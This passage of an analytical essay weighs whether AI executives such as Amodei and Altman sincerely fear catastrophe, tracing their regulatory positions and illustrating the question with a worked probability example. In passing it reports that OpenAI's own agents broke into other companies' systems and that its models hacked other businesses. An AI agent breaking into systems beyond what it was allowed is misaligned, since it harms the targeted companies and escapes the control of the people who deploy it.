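| Zuckerberg | Strategy should change if harmful examples emerge | Demonstrated harm | Disputed: real break-ins, but no catastrophe | The voluntary accord |
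| Musk | Criticism of European regulation | None stated | Impossible to judge | Slowing down, and SB 1047 in 2024 |

Amodei's record fits his stated reasons best, except for the October draft. He asked for evidence, said it had arrived and then supported rules that could stop a model.

Altman's record is mixed. He supported a state law before Congress had passed the federal one he wanted, although his argument for federal rules did not require him to. But he had also opposed rules that would slow companies down, and when he decided that slowing down was necessary, he did not ask for a rule requiring it. Either he had another objection to government power over releases, or he trusted companies to slow down without being forced to.

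### Why did their positions change?

The simplest explanation, that the executives learned from events, fits only some of the evidence. Altman began to talk about pacing after OpenAI's own agents had broken into other companies, and Amodei's demands generally grew as models became more dangerous. But the draft bill offered weaker controls after the Hugging Face incident than Amodei had proposed before it.

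Politics could explain some of the weakness, but not all of it. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and Republicans controlled Congress when Anthropic circulated its draft. Amodei asked for more at the end of November, after Democrats had won both houses. However, the sponsors of the stronger FRONTIER Act included a Republican, Jay Obernolte, so Anthropic did not have to propose so little to be taken seriously. The political climate also does not explain why OpenAI left government out of an essay it published after the elections.

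Commercial interest could also explain the draft. Hashim thinks it reads as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic by having competitors adopt practices it already follows. Karpf also says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The November essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic sold shares to the public, when strict proposals could no longer endanger the sale. But Amodei had called for mandatory tests in June and a slowdown in September, when such proposals could still have endangered it, and a six-week training delay would hurt any company in a close race.

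The election, the share sale and the backlash against the draft all came in the seven weeks before Amodei's stricter proposal, and each could have influenced it, so the timing doesn't show what prompted it. OpenAI's conduct is equally ambiguous. It said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That may show real concern, but OpenAI might also have struggled to attract investors so soon after its models had hacked other businesses.

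#### What conduct can reveal about belief

Supporting a rule is better evidence of concern when the rule goes against the supporter's interests. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an executive sincerely fears catastrophe. If 90 percent of sincere executives and 60 percent of insincere ones would support a transparency law that demands little of them, support for it raises the observer's estimate of sincerity only to 60 percent. If 50 percent of sincere executives but only 10 percent of insincere ones would support a law that could stop their own training runs, support for that law raises the estimate to about 83 percent.

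These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A sincere executive might also oppose the stricter law because they distrust the regulator or think the law would fail, so refusing to support it is weaker evidence of insincerity than supporting it is of sincerity. In this example, refusal lowers the estimated chance that the executive is sincere from 50 to about 36 percent.

A company's conduct is also imperfect evidence of its leader's beliefs. If Amodei had not read the draft bill, it is weak evidence of how likely he thought catastrophe was, and better evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff were willing to offer Congress and how closely he supervised a text that could have become law.
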